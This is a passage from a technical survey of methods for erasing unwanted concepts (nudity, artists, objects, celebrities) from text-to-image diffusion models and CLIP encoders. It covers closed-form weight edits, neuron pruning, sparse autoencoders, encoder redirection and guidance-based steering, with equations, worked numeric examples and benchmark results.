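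MiM-MU often fails to preserve concepts closely related to the target, as expected from Bui and colleagues' results for the empty prompt. When Cheng and colleagues erased bird species, the model unlearned with MiM-MU drew neighbouring species correctly 47.5% of the time, compared with 78.3% for SalUn, which included those neighbours in its training. With dog breeds, both methods kept fewer than 40% of the neighbours.

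The older methods do worse in the test by Xiao and colleagues. When they used ESD to remove one object from six styles in sequence, it erased the object in every image, but accuracy was only 11.9% for the same object in other styles and 24.0% for other objects. UCE, which edits the weights with a closed-form calculation, performed about as poorly. Their own method trains the denoiser's internal features for the object to differ between the permitted and forbidden styles. It erased the object in 91.1% of images, with accuracy of 84.2% for the same object in other styles and 82.5% for other objects. Their main comparison includes neither SalUn nor MiM-MU, so the favourable figures for MiM-MU come only from its developers.

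## Editing the layers and neurons that carry a concept

A developer can calculate replacements for the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers in under a minute, without training. Each matrix is a single linear layer, whose best weights can be found with a formula. Retraining a whole denoiser takes many small steps because it has no such formula.

### Solving for new attention weights

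*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) builds on TIME, which changes an image model's default assumptions (that roses are red, for instance), and MEMIT, which rewrites facts in language models. Its method, UCE, starts from a list of concepts to protect and a list of concepts to erase, each of the latter paired with a substitute, such as "art" for the painter Kelly McKernan or an empty prompt for "nudity".

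Let $W_{\text{old}}$ be a key or value matrix, $c_i$ the embedding of a concept to erase, $c_i^*$ the embedding of its substitute and $c_j$ the embedding of a protected concept. UCE chooses the new matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in sending each erased concept to its substitute's output. The second is the change in the outputs of the protected concepts. At the minimum the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

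$$\sum_{i \in E} (W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^*)\, c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} (W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j)\, c_j^T = 0$$

Moving everything that contains $W$ to one side and multiplying by an inverse gives the solution:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} W_{\text{old}}\, c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the old matrix is the identity, which returns every vector unchanged. The developer wants to send (1, 0) to (0, 1) and to protect (0, 1). The second bracket is then the identity too, and

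$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves (0, 1) where it was, so both errors are zero. Now suppose the developer protects (0.6, 0.8) instead. The formula gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 1.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

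Again (1, 0) goes to (0, 1), and (0.6, 0.8) stays put. But (0, 1), which the developer no longer protects, moves to (0.75, 0.25). This is because (0, 1) equals 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) − 0.75 × (1, 0), and a linear layer must combine the outputs in the same proportions, which gives 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) − 0.75 × (0, 1) = (0.75, 0.25). Similarly, the output for a painter whom the developer did not list shifts if his embedding is partly a mixture of erased and protected ones.

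Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and a short list of concepts does not cover them all, so the second bracket has no inverse. Gandikota and colleagues solve this by also protecting every axis of the embedding space. This limits drift in all directions but makes the edit inexact. In the first example, giving the axes a weight of 0.1 would send (1, 0) to about (0.09, 0.91), which still contains a little of the old output.

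Drift was mild when the other concepts were unlike the erased one. On the ten object classes from the ESD tests, with no protected concepts, UCE cut the classifier's accuracy on the erased class to 2.6% on average. Accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at about 80%, whereas ESD-u had lowered it. But when the researchers erased ten artists, they had to protect at least 500 others to keep artists on neither list almost unchanged.

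Another test took 1,000 artists, erased some and protected the rest. With up to 100 artists erased, images of everyday scenes remained about as good as before, with an FID of 15.1 against 14.5 for the original model. With 500 erased, the FID was 72.4, and the images no longer matched their captions well.

### Erasing the embeddings that remain

The second matrix in the example has another weakness. The erased concept's name no longer produces its original output, (1, 0), but the vector (−1/3, 4/3) does.

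Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found the same in Stable Diffusion. After a UCE edit, the word "nudity" produced landscapes, while a different embedding still produced nude images. Their method, RECE, turns this into a loop:

1. Erase the concept with UCE.
2. Calculate the embedding whose outputs in the edited matrices come closest to the concept's original outputs.
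3. Erase that embedding with UCE as well.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

Step 2 also has a closed-form solution, so the whole process takes 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for UCE and about an hour for ESD on the same graphics card. Step 2 penalizes long vectors because erasing a vector close to zero hardly changes the matrices. Without the penalty, pictures of unrelated subjects deteriorated badly. For nudity, the embeddings found in the first three rounds still produced nude images but later ones did not, so further rounds would only have damaged the model.

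On the I2P prompts, the nudity detector found 646 exposed body parts in the original model's images, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. Concept Ablation had the next lowest count, 95, but it altered ordinary images more than RECE did. RECE removed male nudity less thoroughly, reducing the count from 56 to 10, while female nudity fell from 204 to 8. Gong and colleagues attribute this to the model's associations with the word "nudity". In 60 images generated from that word alone, the detector found 89 female body parts and one male. RECE searches for whatever the model associates with the concept's name, so it inherits that bias. Its repeated searches also miss some ways of producing nudity, since prompts optimised with access to the weights still recovered it in about 65% of attempts.

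### Combining edits with adapters

UCE acts on the words that name a concept, but the text encoder also spreads information about the concept to other words in the prompt. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *MACE* that Stable Diffusion can still draw a puppy after they replace the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker. MACE first removes the traces of the concept from the other words, then removes the concept from its own name.

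The first stage applies a closed-form edit, like UCE's, to the words surrounding the concept's name. In "a photo of an airplane", the edit gives "photo" the keys and values that word would have in "a photo of the sky". The keys and values for "airplane" stay the same at this stage.

MACE next trains a separate adapter for each concept. An adapter is a small trainable addition to a weight matrix. Here it is the product of two thin matrices, so it has far fewer numbers than the matrix it changes. MACE generates eight pictures of the concept, uses a segmentation model to mark the object in them, and trains the adapter for 50 steps to reduce the attention from those regions to the concept's name. Training concentrates on the later, less noisy steps of generation because the early steps form only the vague outline of a face that could be anyone's. Changing those early steps to erase Bill Clinton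 would also degrade pictures of Bill Murray.

Finally, another least-squares formula merges the adapters into one matrix, chosen to give each erased concept the output its own adapter would give and to leave other concepts unchanged.

Lu and colleagues tested MACE on 200 celebrities, erasing 100 and keeping 100. A face detector's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 4.3% on the erased group and from 93.9% to 84.6% on the kept group. Every stage contributed to this result, and the first edit alone left 67.8% of the erased celebrities recognisable. Averaging the adapters and training them equally on all steps made the erased faces vanish but lowered accuracy on the kept ones to 32.2%. With the merging formula but still no emphasis on later steps, accuracy was 18.7% on the erased group and 61.8% on the kept group.

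MACE also handles synonyms better than UCE. After each method had erased an object class, prompts with a synonym still produced the object in 10.5% of images for MACE and 23.2% for UCE. But MACE needs training for every concept and depends on the denoising process. For that reason, *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) excludes it from a comparison that covers autoregressive generators. The comparison does include UCE, which works on any model with linear cross-attention projections.

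### Fifty concepts at once

Lu and colleagues report that MACE's balance between erasing target concepts and keeping others worsened as the number of erased concepts rose from 10 to 100, and they expect problems with thousands. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a method called EMCID can make more than 1,000 modifications at once, though a modification need not be an erasure.

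*Forget Many, Forget Right* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested large-scale erasure on 50 varied ImageNet classes, from tigers to traffic lights. A second test used five groups of five similar classes. In each group, the researchers erased two classes, such as golden and Labrador retrievers, and tried to keep the other three, such as pugs and German shepherds. Apart from the FID, the table's figures are classifier accuracies in per cent.

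| Method | 50 classes: targets still recognised | 50 classes: FID | Look-alikes: targets still recognised | Look-alikes: neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.7 | 13.9 | 83.9 | 86.6 |
| ESD | 19.6 | 18.1 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| MACE | 78.9 | 17.7 | 76.4 | 78.6 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 56.8 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| RECE | 0.0 | 62.6 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| ScaPre | 3.9 | 17.2 | 5.8 | 76.3 |

UCE and RECE score zero on the 50 classes because the edited models can hardly generate anything. The look-alike test shows the same drift as the worked example on a larger scale, and the models lose the ability to generate pugs as well as retrievers. UCE worked on 100 artists in its original paper, but that edit also protected 900 others. Deng and colleagues used UCE's recommended settings, and a long list of protected classes might have delayed the collapse.

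MACE barely erased anything here, although its own paper reports that it left only 8.5% of single objects recognisable. Objects may be harder to erase than celebrities for a method that works through names, or the configuration may not have suited the task.

ScaPre, Deng and colleagues' own method, is also a closed-form edit and takes about two minutes for 50 concepts. When many concepts share a direction in the embedding space, their edits to the matrix conflict, so ScaPre penalises large weights along those shared directions. It also measures how well each output channel's activity predicts whether a prompt names a target, and concentrates the edit on the channels that predict it best. Finally, it moves the edited matrix partway back towards the original's overall structure. The channel scores matter most for precision. Without them, accuracy on the concepts to keep fell from 72.1% to 55.2%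 when ScaPre erased 50 concepts.

The published equations do not fully account for these results. The central one is

$$BW + WA = V C^T$$

where $C$ holds the erased embeddings, $V$ the outputs they should have, $A$ the penalties on shared directions and $B$ the channel scores. According to Deng and colleagues, $V$ is often zero. The only solution is then $W = 0$, a matrix that would cancel the influence of every prompt, and the last step would leave it at zero. The working method presumably includes something that the printed equation omits.

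### Switching off selected weights

All of these edits change how the denoiser takes in a prompt's words. Other methods search for the weights that generate the concept and set them to zero. *Empty SPACE* (2026) combines the two approaches by repeating UCE's update in a way that leaves the attention matrices sparse, with many entries equal to zero.

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, turn to the feed-forward layers, which process each position of the latent grid after the attention layers have mixed in the prompt. Such a layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the resulting activations $h$ by a second matrix $W$. ConceptPrune scores each weight in the second matrix by its size times the strength of the activation it receives:

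$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert h_j \rVert$$

The score comes from Wanda, a method for shrinking language models by deleting their least important weights. ConceptPrune computes it twice, once for prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and once for prompts such as "a cat". It deletes a weight if its score for the first set is near the top of its row and higher than its score for the second. For example, a weight of 0.5 whose activation is 4 with Van Gogh's name and 1 without it scores 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so it is a candidate for deletion. A weight of 0.9 with activations of 3.0 and 3.2 scores 2.7 and 2.88. ConceptPrune keeps this second weight, even though its Van Gogh score is higher than the first weight's, because it scores at least as high for ordinary cat pictures.

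ConceptPrune (Chavhan and colleagues) does this for roughly the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and deletes every weight that qualified at any of those steps. On the I2P prompts, the number of images with nudity fell from 796 to 47. When it erased single objects, 1.8% of the images still showed the erased class, and accuracy on the other classes was 80.4%, about the same as for UCE. The method needs no training, only a set of prompts and one run of the model on each.

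Removing several concepts at once is harder, because deleting every weight that matters to any of them removes weights that all pictures need. *Forget-It-All* (Deng, Hui and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by scoring weights more selectively and sparing those that many of the concepts share. The score also takes into account how closely a weight's input follows the output it feeds. It then compares prompts with and without the concept, and counts only the amount by which the average with the concept exceeds the average without it plus one standard deviation. If a weight averages 5 with golf balls in the prompt and 3 without, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 = 1.5. The method draws up one list of weights per concept and spares any weight that appears on at least 60% of the lists (80% for artistic styles).

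Forget-It-All left 1.9% of the targets recognisable when erasing ten objects at once, compared with 7.3% for ConceptPrune and 8.6% for UCE. When it erased five objects and kept five, accuracy on the kept classes was 76.7%, compared with 52.4% for ConceptPrune. The method also worked on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, where it left 3.2% of the targets recognisable and UCE left 12.6%.

### How few weights carry a concept

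These results are the main evidence that a concept depends on a small part of the network. ConceptPrune deletes less than 3% of the feed-forward weights it examines, or about 0.12% of the model. Both papers call these individual weights "neurons", although the word usually means a unit with many weights. The location of the deleted weights also matters. When Deng and colleagues deleted weights from the second feed-forward matrices, 1.9% of the targets survived, compared with 38.9% when they applied the same procedure to the cross-attention keys and 73.4% when they applied it to the cross-attention values.

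Chavhan and colleagues compared prompts about men with prompts about women, deleted the weights specific to one group, and asked the model for pictures of people in 35 professions. The person's apparent gender switched in 87% of cases, though sometimes the person disappeared from the picture.

This does not show that a concept is stored only in those weights. UCE erases the same objects by changing keys and values, without editing the feed-forward layers. Drawing a church takes a series of computational steps. Disrupting one step is enough to stop the model from drawing a church for ordinary prompts, but the steps before and after it remain in the weights.

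Some of the selected weights also serve more than one concept. Forget-It-All's lists for ten quite different objects, including a fish, a church and a petrol pump, contain 207,571 weights in all, and about a fifth appear on at least two lists. Only 1,348 appear on six or more, but keeping them raised the score for how well everyday images match their captions from 28.3 to 29.5. The original model scored 31.4. Related concepts overlap more. When ConceptPrune deleted the weights for "English springer", the model also lost a few other dog breeds.

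Some concepts also require editing more weights than others. Deng and colleagues selected at most 0.7% of the weights in a layer for a church or a tench, but allowed up to 3% for a golf ball or a parachute. Removing more objects also does more damage. They judged image quality acceptable with up to 45 objects removed and expect it to degrade when the number reaches the hundreds.

### Separating mixed activations

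*SAEmnesia* (2025) assumes instead that diffusion models spread each concept over many activations and mix it with others. If so, no choice of weights or units will isolate a concept, but describing the activations differently might. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If the activations for a church at sunset are 3 × a "church" feature plus 2 × a "sunset" feature, a developer can remove the "church" term and pass the rest back to the denoiser.

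*SAeUron* (2025) unlearns concepts using an autoencoder trained on a diffusion model's activations, without labels for the concept each image shows. The method finds the features that respond to the target concept and suppresses them during generation. It had the best results on UnlearnCanvas when it appeared, and it can unlearn new concepts one after another. Developers can inspect which features it suppresses. It slows generation by about 10%, and training the autoencoder requires storing a large volume of activations.

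Erasure depends on whether the autoencoder has found a clean feature for the target. SAeUron could erase some concepts absent from the autoencoder's training, but with lower accuracy. Two later methods explicitly train the autoencoder to separate concepts. SAEmnesia uses supervision, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training signal that pushes the feature patterns of different concepts apart while allowing each concept to use many features.

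All three leave the diffusion model's own weights unchanged, so they only suppress a concept. Anyone who has the weights can generate images without the autoencoder.

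## Redirecting unsafe inputs to safe regions of the latent space

Redirection is simplest in a generator that turns one vector into one picture, because a developer can move that vector. Two older kinds of image generator, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs), work this way. In a GAN, a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. A VAE is an autoencoder whose training also arranges the compressed vectors so that randomly drawn ones give plausible images. Neither needs a prompt, because the model turns a randomly drawn latent vector $z$ into an image, such as a face.

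### Moving one latent vector

Moon, Cho and Kim (2024), in *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs*, remove a single feature, such as glasses, from such a generator. They assume that the training data are no longer available, so the method works only with images that the model itself generates:

1. A user looks through generated faces and marks those with glasses.
2. The program averages the latent vectors of the marked faces and subtracts the average for the unmarked ones. The difference, $z_e$, is the direction of "glasses" in the latent space.
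3. For any new vector $z$, the program measures how far it extends in that direction and compares the result with a threshold $t$, the average for the faces in step 1.
4. The developer freezes one copy of the generator, $f$, and trains another, $g$. Below the threshold, $g$ learns to reproduce the image that $f$ makes from $z$. Above it, $g$ learns to produce the image that $f$ makes from a shifted vector $\hat z$.

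The measurement and the shift are

$$\text{proj}(z) = \frac{z_e^{T} z}{\lVert z_e\rVert}, \qquad \hat z = z - \big(\text{proj}(z) - t\big)\, z_e$$

Suppose that latent vectors have two numbers, $z_e$ is (1, 0) and $t$ is 1. The vector (1.8, 0.7) extends 1.8 in the direction of glasses, so the shift moves it back by 0.8 to (1.0, 0.7). The second number, which might control hair colour, stays the same. After training, $g$ turns the original vector (1.8, 0.7) into the face without glasses, so the shift isn't needed when using the model.

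The loss is the average absolute difference between the pixels of the two images. That measure tends to produce blurred pictures, so Moon and colleagues add a term that compares contrast and structure.

They tested the method on StyleGAN, a GAN that produces detailed portraits. The share of faces with glasses fell from 6.16% to 0.19%, and the share with beards from 21.96% to 1.37%. Image quality declined slightly, with the FID rising from about 21 to between 24 and 26. Unlearning a feature from a face generator took about ten minutes on four GPUs, whereas training one such generator, ProgGAN, takes about three days on eight.

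For some models, the researchers also compared the unlearned model with one trained on data without the feature. ProgGAN produced fringes in 0.42% of faces after unlearning, against 0.49% for the comparison model. A large VAE did worse on beards, with 2.41% against 1.09%. These comparisons are weaker than they appear, because the paper describes the comparison models as trained from scratch, but according to its appendix their training started from the original models' weights.

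The method assumes that one direction in the latent space stands for glasses and nothing else. In a user study, thirteen participants compared faces made from the same vector before and after unlearning. Apart from the glasses, they saw no change in 45% of cases, changes to one or two features in 43%, and changes to more than two in 12%. The other changes occurred mainly because people with glasses in the training photographs tend to be older, so the average difference between the two groups of vectors also contains some of the difference between old and young faces.

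Moon and colleagues also tested whether someone with access to the model could bring back a removed feature by adjusting the latent vectors. The adjustments raised the share of faces with a fringe from 0.96% to 5.54% in the unlearned model, and from 3.54% to 14.28% in the original. The unlearned generator resists better, but some vectors near the ordinary ones still produce the feature.

*Adapt then Unlearn* (Tiwary, Guha and colleagues, 2023) takes a different approach for GANs. It trains a copy of the model to produce only unwanted images, then trains the original on acceptable ones, with a penalty that keeps the original's weights away from the copy's.

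### Retraining the encoder with matched pairs

Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, so a developer can redirect unsafe requests by retraining that encoder without changing the denoiser. *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi et al., 2023) retrains both CLIP's text and image encoders, because other systems use CLIP to search for pictures or describe them.

Let $\mathcal{T}_0$ be the original text encoder, $\mathcal{T}$ the retrained one, $t^*$ an unsafe caption and $c(t^*)$ the same caption with the unsafe content taken out. The aim is

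$$\mathcal{T}(t^*) \approx \mathcal{T}(c(t^*)) \approx \mathcal{T}_0(c(t^*))$$

The first part of the formula requires the new encoder to ignore the unsafe content. The second requires the cleaned caption to keep its old embedding, so that a denoiser trained with the original encoder still works with the new encoder. The image encoder has to meet the same two conditions.

The encoders learn from examples because no formula can make an unsafe caption safe. Each of the 165,000 entries in the training set, ViSU, contains a safe caption, a matching safe image, an unsafe caption and an unsafe image. The safe and unsafe halves of an entry are meant to show similar scenes. The unsafe halves cover twenty categories, including hate, violence, nudity, drug use and theft.

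Training combines four losses. One redirection loss compares items of the same kind. With $v$ for a safe image, $v^*$ for its unsafe counterpart, and $\mathcal{V}_0$ and $\mathcal{V}$ for the old and new image encoders, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\cos\big(\mathcal{T}(t_i^*), \mathcal{T}_0(t_i)\big) + \cos\big(\mathcal{V}(v_i^*), \mathcal{V}_0(v_i)\big)\Big]$$

Minimising it turns each unsafe embedding towards the original embedding of its safe partner. The other redirection loss works across the two kinds, and brings unsafe captions close to safe images and unsafe images close to safe captions. It is a contrastive loss, like the one that trained CLIP in the first place. For an unsafe caption, the term is

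$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\mathcal{T}(t_i^*), \mathcal{V}_0(v_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\cos(\mathcal{T}(t_i^*), \mathcal{V}_0(v_j))/\tau\big)}$$

The fraction is the assigned safe image's share of the caption's total similarity to all $N$ safe images in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect this share. Training increases the share by moving the caption towards its assigned safe image and away from the others.

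On their own, these two losses would damage the embeddings of ordinary captions and images. Two preservation losses prevent some of this damage. They have the same forms but take safe inputs instead of unsafe ones, so they keep the embeddings of safe captions and images near their original positions.

### What Safe-CLIP changed

In an image search, CLIP ranks images by their similarity to a caption. Poppi and colleagues used unsafe captions to search a collection of both the safe and the unsafe test images. The safe counterpart ranked first for 2.0% of the captions with the original CLIP and 8.0% with Safe-CLIP. For searches with unsafe images, the safe caption ranked first 19.1% of the time with Safe-CLIP, up from 4.5%. Safe-CLIP also ranked the right image first for 45.9% of safe captions, up from 36.8%. That last gain probably comes from the extra training on everyday captions rather than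 from redirection, since a version trained without the redirection losses did at least as well.

A stricter test mixed real explicit photographs with 10,000 ordinary web images. The top result for an unsafe caption was an unsafe picture in 57.1% of cases with CLIP and 8.4% with Safe-CLIP. The improvement was smaller for the Socio-Moral Image Database, whose pictures show harm, inequality and discrimination as well as violence. There the rate fell from 47.8% to 16.7% for text queries, but only from 41.4% to 34.5% for image queries.

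To test image generation, the researchers put the new text encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used two classifiers to check the images. On unsafe captions from the ViSU test set, the share of inappropriate images dropped from 26.2% to 3.6%. On the I2P prompts, which real users wrote, it dropped only from 35.7% to 22.2%. One likely reason is that the ViSU test captions resemble the training captions. Another is that most I2P prompts do not mention anything unsafe. GPT-3.5 classified the text of 13.9% of them as unsafe, compared with 79.1% of the ViSU captions. When the unsafe content comes from the denoiser's own associations, the prompt contains little for the encoder to redirect.

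Safe-CLIP's image encoder can also replace the original one in LLaVA, a language model that describes pictures. The replacement reduced the rate of unsafe descriptions from 62.6% to 26.7% when LLaVA was given real nude photographs.

### The cost of fixed targets

CLIP can sort images into categories without training for the task. It compares an image with a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a tulip", and picks the closest. This method, called zero-shot classification, is a good test of whether retraining has damaged CLIP's general knowledge. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, retrained Safe-CLIP and measured its accuracy on 11 image datasets. It averaged 52.2%, 22 percentage points below the original CLIP's 74.3%.

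They blame the use of fixed pairs and, in part, the quality of those pairs. In one ViSU example, a caption about a gun on a table next to a child is paired with a safe caption about a cake on a table next to fruit. In another, a man stealing from a grocery store becomes a man on a snowboard. Training on such pairs teaches the encoder to map theft to the embedding of snowboarding.

Even when an unsafe caption is paired with a suitable safe image, the contrastive loss can weaken other good matches, because it treats every other safe image in the batch as wrong. For example, a batch may contain two safe images that suit the caption equally well, only one of which is its assigned partner. If the caption has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with both and the temperature is 0.1, the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Moving the caption away from the second image until their cosine similarity is 0.1 reduces the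 loss to 0.13, so training teaches the encoder to separate the caption from an image that suits it.

Yousaf and colleagues replace this loss with one that contains a single wrong answer, the original unsafe item. For an unsafe image it is

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \exp\big[\cos(\mathcal{V}(v^*), \mathcal{T}_0(t^*)) - \cos(\mathcal{V}(v^*), \mathcal{T}_0(t))\big]\Big)$$

Suppose the image has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its unsafe caption and 0.3 with the safe one. The loss is log(1 + e^0.5), or 0.97. If training swaps the two values, the loss falls to log(1 + e^−0.5), or 0.47. Other safe captions do not appear in the formula, so the loss does not directly push them away from the image.

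The second change replaces each unsafe caption's assigned partners with the closest safe caption in the whole dataset and that caption's image. The original CLIP is used to find these matches before training. The example with the gun and the child is now redirected to a child sitting at a table with some food. Finally, training starts with the unsafe captions that are already close to a safe one and adds the more distant ones later.

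Together these changes raised zero-shot accuracy to 60.2%, a gain of 8 points over Safe-CLIP. The paper also reports what each change added:

| Version | Zero-shot accuracy (%) | Unsafe caption finds its safe image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP, retrained | 52.2 | 14.5 |
| With the new loss | 56.4 | 28.0 |
| With the nearest safe targets as well | 58.6 | 27.9 |
| With easy pairs first as well | 60.2 | 27.9 |

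The new loss accounts for about half of the gain in accuracy and all of the gain in redirection from text. Nearest targets, the paper's main idea, add 2.2 points of accuracy. They may matter more on tests with better-matched pairs. On NSFWCaps, a set of 1,000 closely matched pairs that the researchers built for this purpose, SafeR-CLIP retrieved the safe image from an unsafe caption 79.5% of the time, compared with 35.4% for Safe-CLIP.

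Redirection causes only part of the lost accuracy. A CLIP model that the researchers trained only on the safe half of ViSU scored 67.3%, so further training on a narrow dataset accounts for 7 of the 22 points. SafeR-CLIP loses less accuracy than Safe-CLIP but remains 14 points below the original. The two are about equally safe in image generation. On I2P, 16.0% of SafeR-CLIP's images were inappropriate, against 16.1% for Safe-CLIP and 37.1% for the unmodified model.

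The Safe-CLIP team has since revised its method in *ShieldCLIP* (2026). Some items in the supposedly unsafe half of the data are harmless, so the new method redirects only the items that an automatic check labels unsafe and preserves the rest. The labels are imperfect. In a study of 1,000 pairs, people agreed with 86% of the text labels and 81% of the image labels.

### Marking unsafe content instead of hiding it

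A model that gives violent and peaceful scenes the same embedding cannot tell them apart. For this reason, *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model should recognise unsafe content rather than unlearn it, so that its operator can decide whether to block, redirect or show it. A content moderator, for example, has to find the violent pictures in a collection, and Safe-CLIP's training makes that harder.

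The HySAC model keeps unsafe content in a separate region. It places embeddings in hyperbolic space, a curved space where the available room grows very quickly with distance from the centre. This suits hierarchies, since a few general concepts can sit near the centre and their many special cases farther out. HySAC treats an unsafe scene as a special case of a safe one. For example, a vase on a table next to a handgun is a more specific scene than a vase on a table. Safe captions lie closest to the centre, followed by safe images, unsafe captions and unsafe images.

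Training enforces this order with cones. Each safe image has a cone that opens away from the centre, and the matching unsafe caption should lie inside it. For an embedding $q$ in a space with curvature $-\kappa$, the angle from the cone's axis to its edge is

$$\omega(q) = \sin^{-1}\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{\kappa}\,\lVert q\rVert}\right)$$

With $\kappa = 1$, the angle is 30° for an embedding of length 0.4 and 11.5° for one of length 1, so more specific concepts have narrower cones. An unsafe caption 20° off the axis would lie inside the first cone but 8.5° outside the second. The loss is the angle by which the caption falls outside the cone. Contrastive losses also keep captions close to their matching images.

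The program obtains a safe result from an unsafe query by moving the query's embedding along a straight path towards the centre and stopping at a boundary calculated from the average distance of safe content. It can also move a query outwards to find unsafe content.

HySAC redirected unsafe inputs much better than Safe-CLIP on the ViSU test set. It ranked the safe image first for 30.5% of unsafe captions, compared with 8.0% for Safe-CLIP, and the safe caption first for 42.1% of unsafe images, compared with 19.1%. Without the cones that link safe images to unsafe captions, HySAC ranked the safe image first for 1.4% of unsafe captions. On real photographs, HySAC returned a safe result more often than Safe-CLIP in five of six comparisons. The exception was text searches in the Socio-Moral Image Database, where HySAC returned a safe result 80.1% of the time and Safe-CLIP 83.4%.

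The reverse test measures how often a model, given an unsafe caption, ranks the matching unsafe image first. CLIP did so 68.4% of the time and Safe-CLIP 47.7%, so Safe-CLIP retains many of the associations it was supposed to unlearn. HySAC did so 81.1% of the time when the program moved the query outwards, because its training strengthens these links. Its safety therefore depends on who controls the direction of the search.

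The distance from the centre can also be used to detect unsafe images. HySAC flagged 99.5% of the images in a sample of nude photographs. On a set of 442 safe and unsafe pictures, it missed 6.8% of the unsafe ones, fewer than any of five dedicated classifiers, but wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe ones, about twice the rate of the next worst classifier. HySAC is harder to use for image generation, because existing generators are built to take CLIP's ordinary embeddings. Yousaf and colleagues call such hyperbolic models currently incompatible with downstream applications, which limits HySAC mainly to search and moderation.

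### Steering away from unsafe content at every step

Changing the encoder does not help when a harmless prompt leads to an unsafe image. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) prompted Stable Diffusion with the word "body" combined with the names of 50 countries, and generated 100 images for each country. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, but for Japan over 75% did. The training data had the same bias. Of the 100 training images closest to "japanese body", 90% were explicit.

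Their method, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), intervenes while the image is taking shape. It extends classifier-free guidance, which pushes each noise prediction in the direction of the prompt. The developer writes a second text, $c_S$, that lists unwanted content such as violence, nudity and drug use. At each step the denoiser makes a third prediction with this text, and the program subtracts a safety term $\gamma$:

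$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) - \gamma\big]$$

$$\gamma = \mu\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big]$$

The factor $\mu$ is separate for every number in the latent grid. It is zero where the prompt's prediction exceeds the safety text's by at least a threshold $\lambda$. Elsewhere it is the size of the difference times a large constant, with a maximum of 1. (The printed equation has a minimum of 1 instead, but the accompanying text describes a cap.)

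Suppose the denoiser predicts 0.20 for one number without a prompt, 0.30 with the user's prompt and 0.31 with the safety text. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and a constant of 1,000, $\mu$ reaches its cap of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.31 − 0.20 = 0.11. At a guidance strength of 5, the result is 0.20 + 5 × (0.10 − 0.11) = 0.15. Ordinary guidance would give 0.70. If the prediction with the safety text were 0.10 instead, the prediction with the user's prompt would exceed it by 0.20, which is more than $\lambda$, so $\gamma$ would be zero and the result would stay at 0.70.

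SLD applies no correction during the first few steps, which fix the overall composition, so that the safe picture resembles the one the user asked for. A momentum term strengthens the correction wherever its direction stays the same from step to step. SLD offers several levels of correction, because a professional artist and a four-year-old child need different limits.

Poppi and colleagues compared their own encoder with SLD and with negative prompts, a simpler technique that replaces the empty prompt in guidance with a description of the unwanted content. The table gives the percentage of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 that were inappropriate.

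| Safeguard | I2P prompts | ViSU captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 26.2 |
| Negative prompts | 24.4 | 16.9 |
| Safe-CLIP | 22.2 | 3.6 |
| SLD, weak | 25.6 | 17.7 |
| SLD, medium | 17.7 | 10.8 |
| SLD, strong | 13.5 | 5.6 |
| SLD, strong, with Safe-CLIP | 13.0 | 1.8 |

Strong SLD works better than Safe-CLIP on I2P, which would make sense if many of those prompts look harmless. Safe-CLIP works better on captions that state the unsafe content openly. Adding Safe-CLIP to strong SLD hardly helps on I2P but removes most of the remaining cases on ViSU.

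### Filtering the words of a prompt

SLD uses the same safety text for every image and needs a third run of the denoiser at each step. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) identifies the particular words that make a prompt unsafe. It needs no training, only a list of terms for the unwanted concept. The embeddings of those terms span a subspace, a flat region of the embedding space that contains all their combinations.

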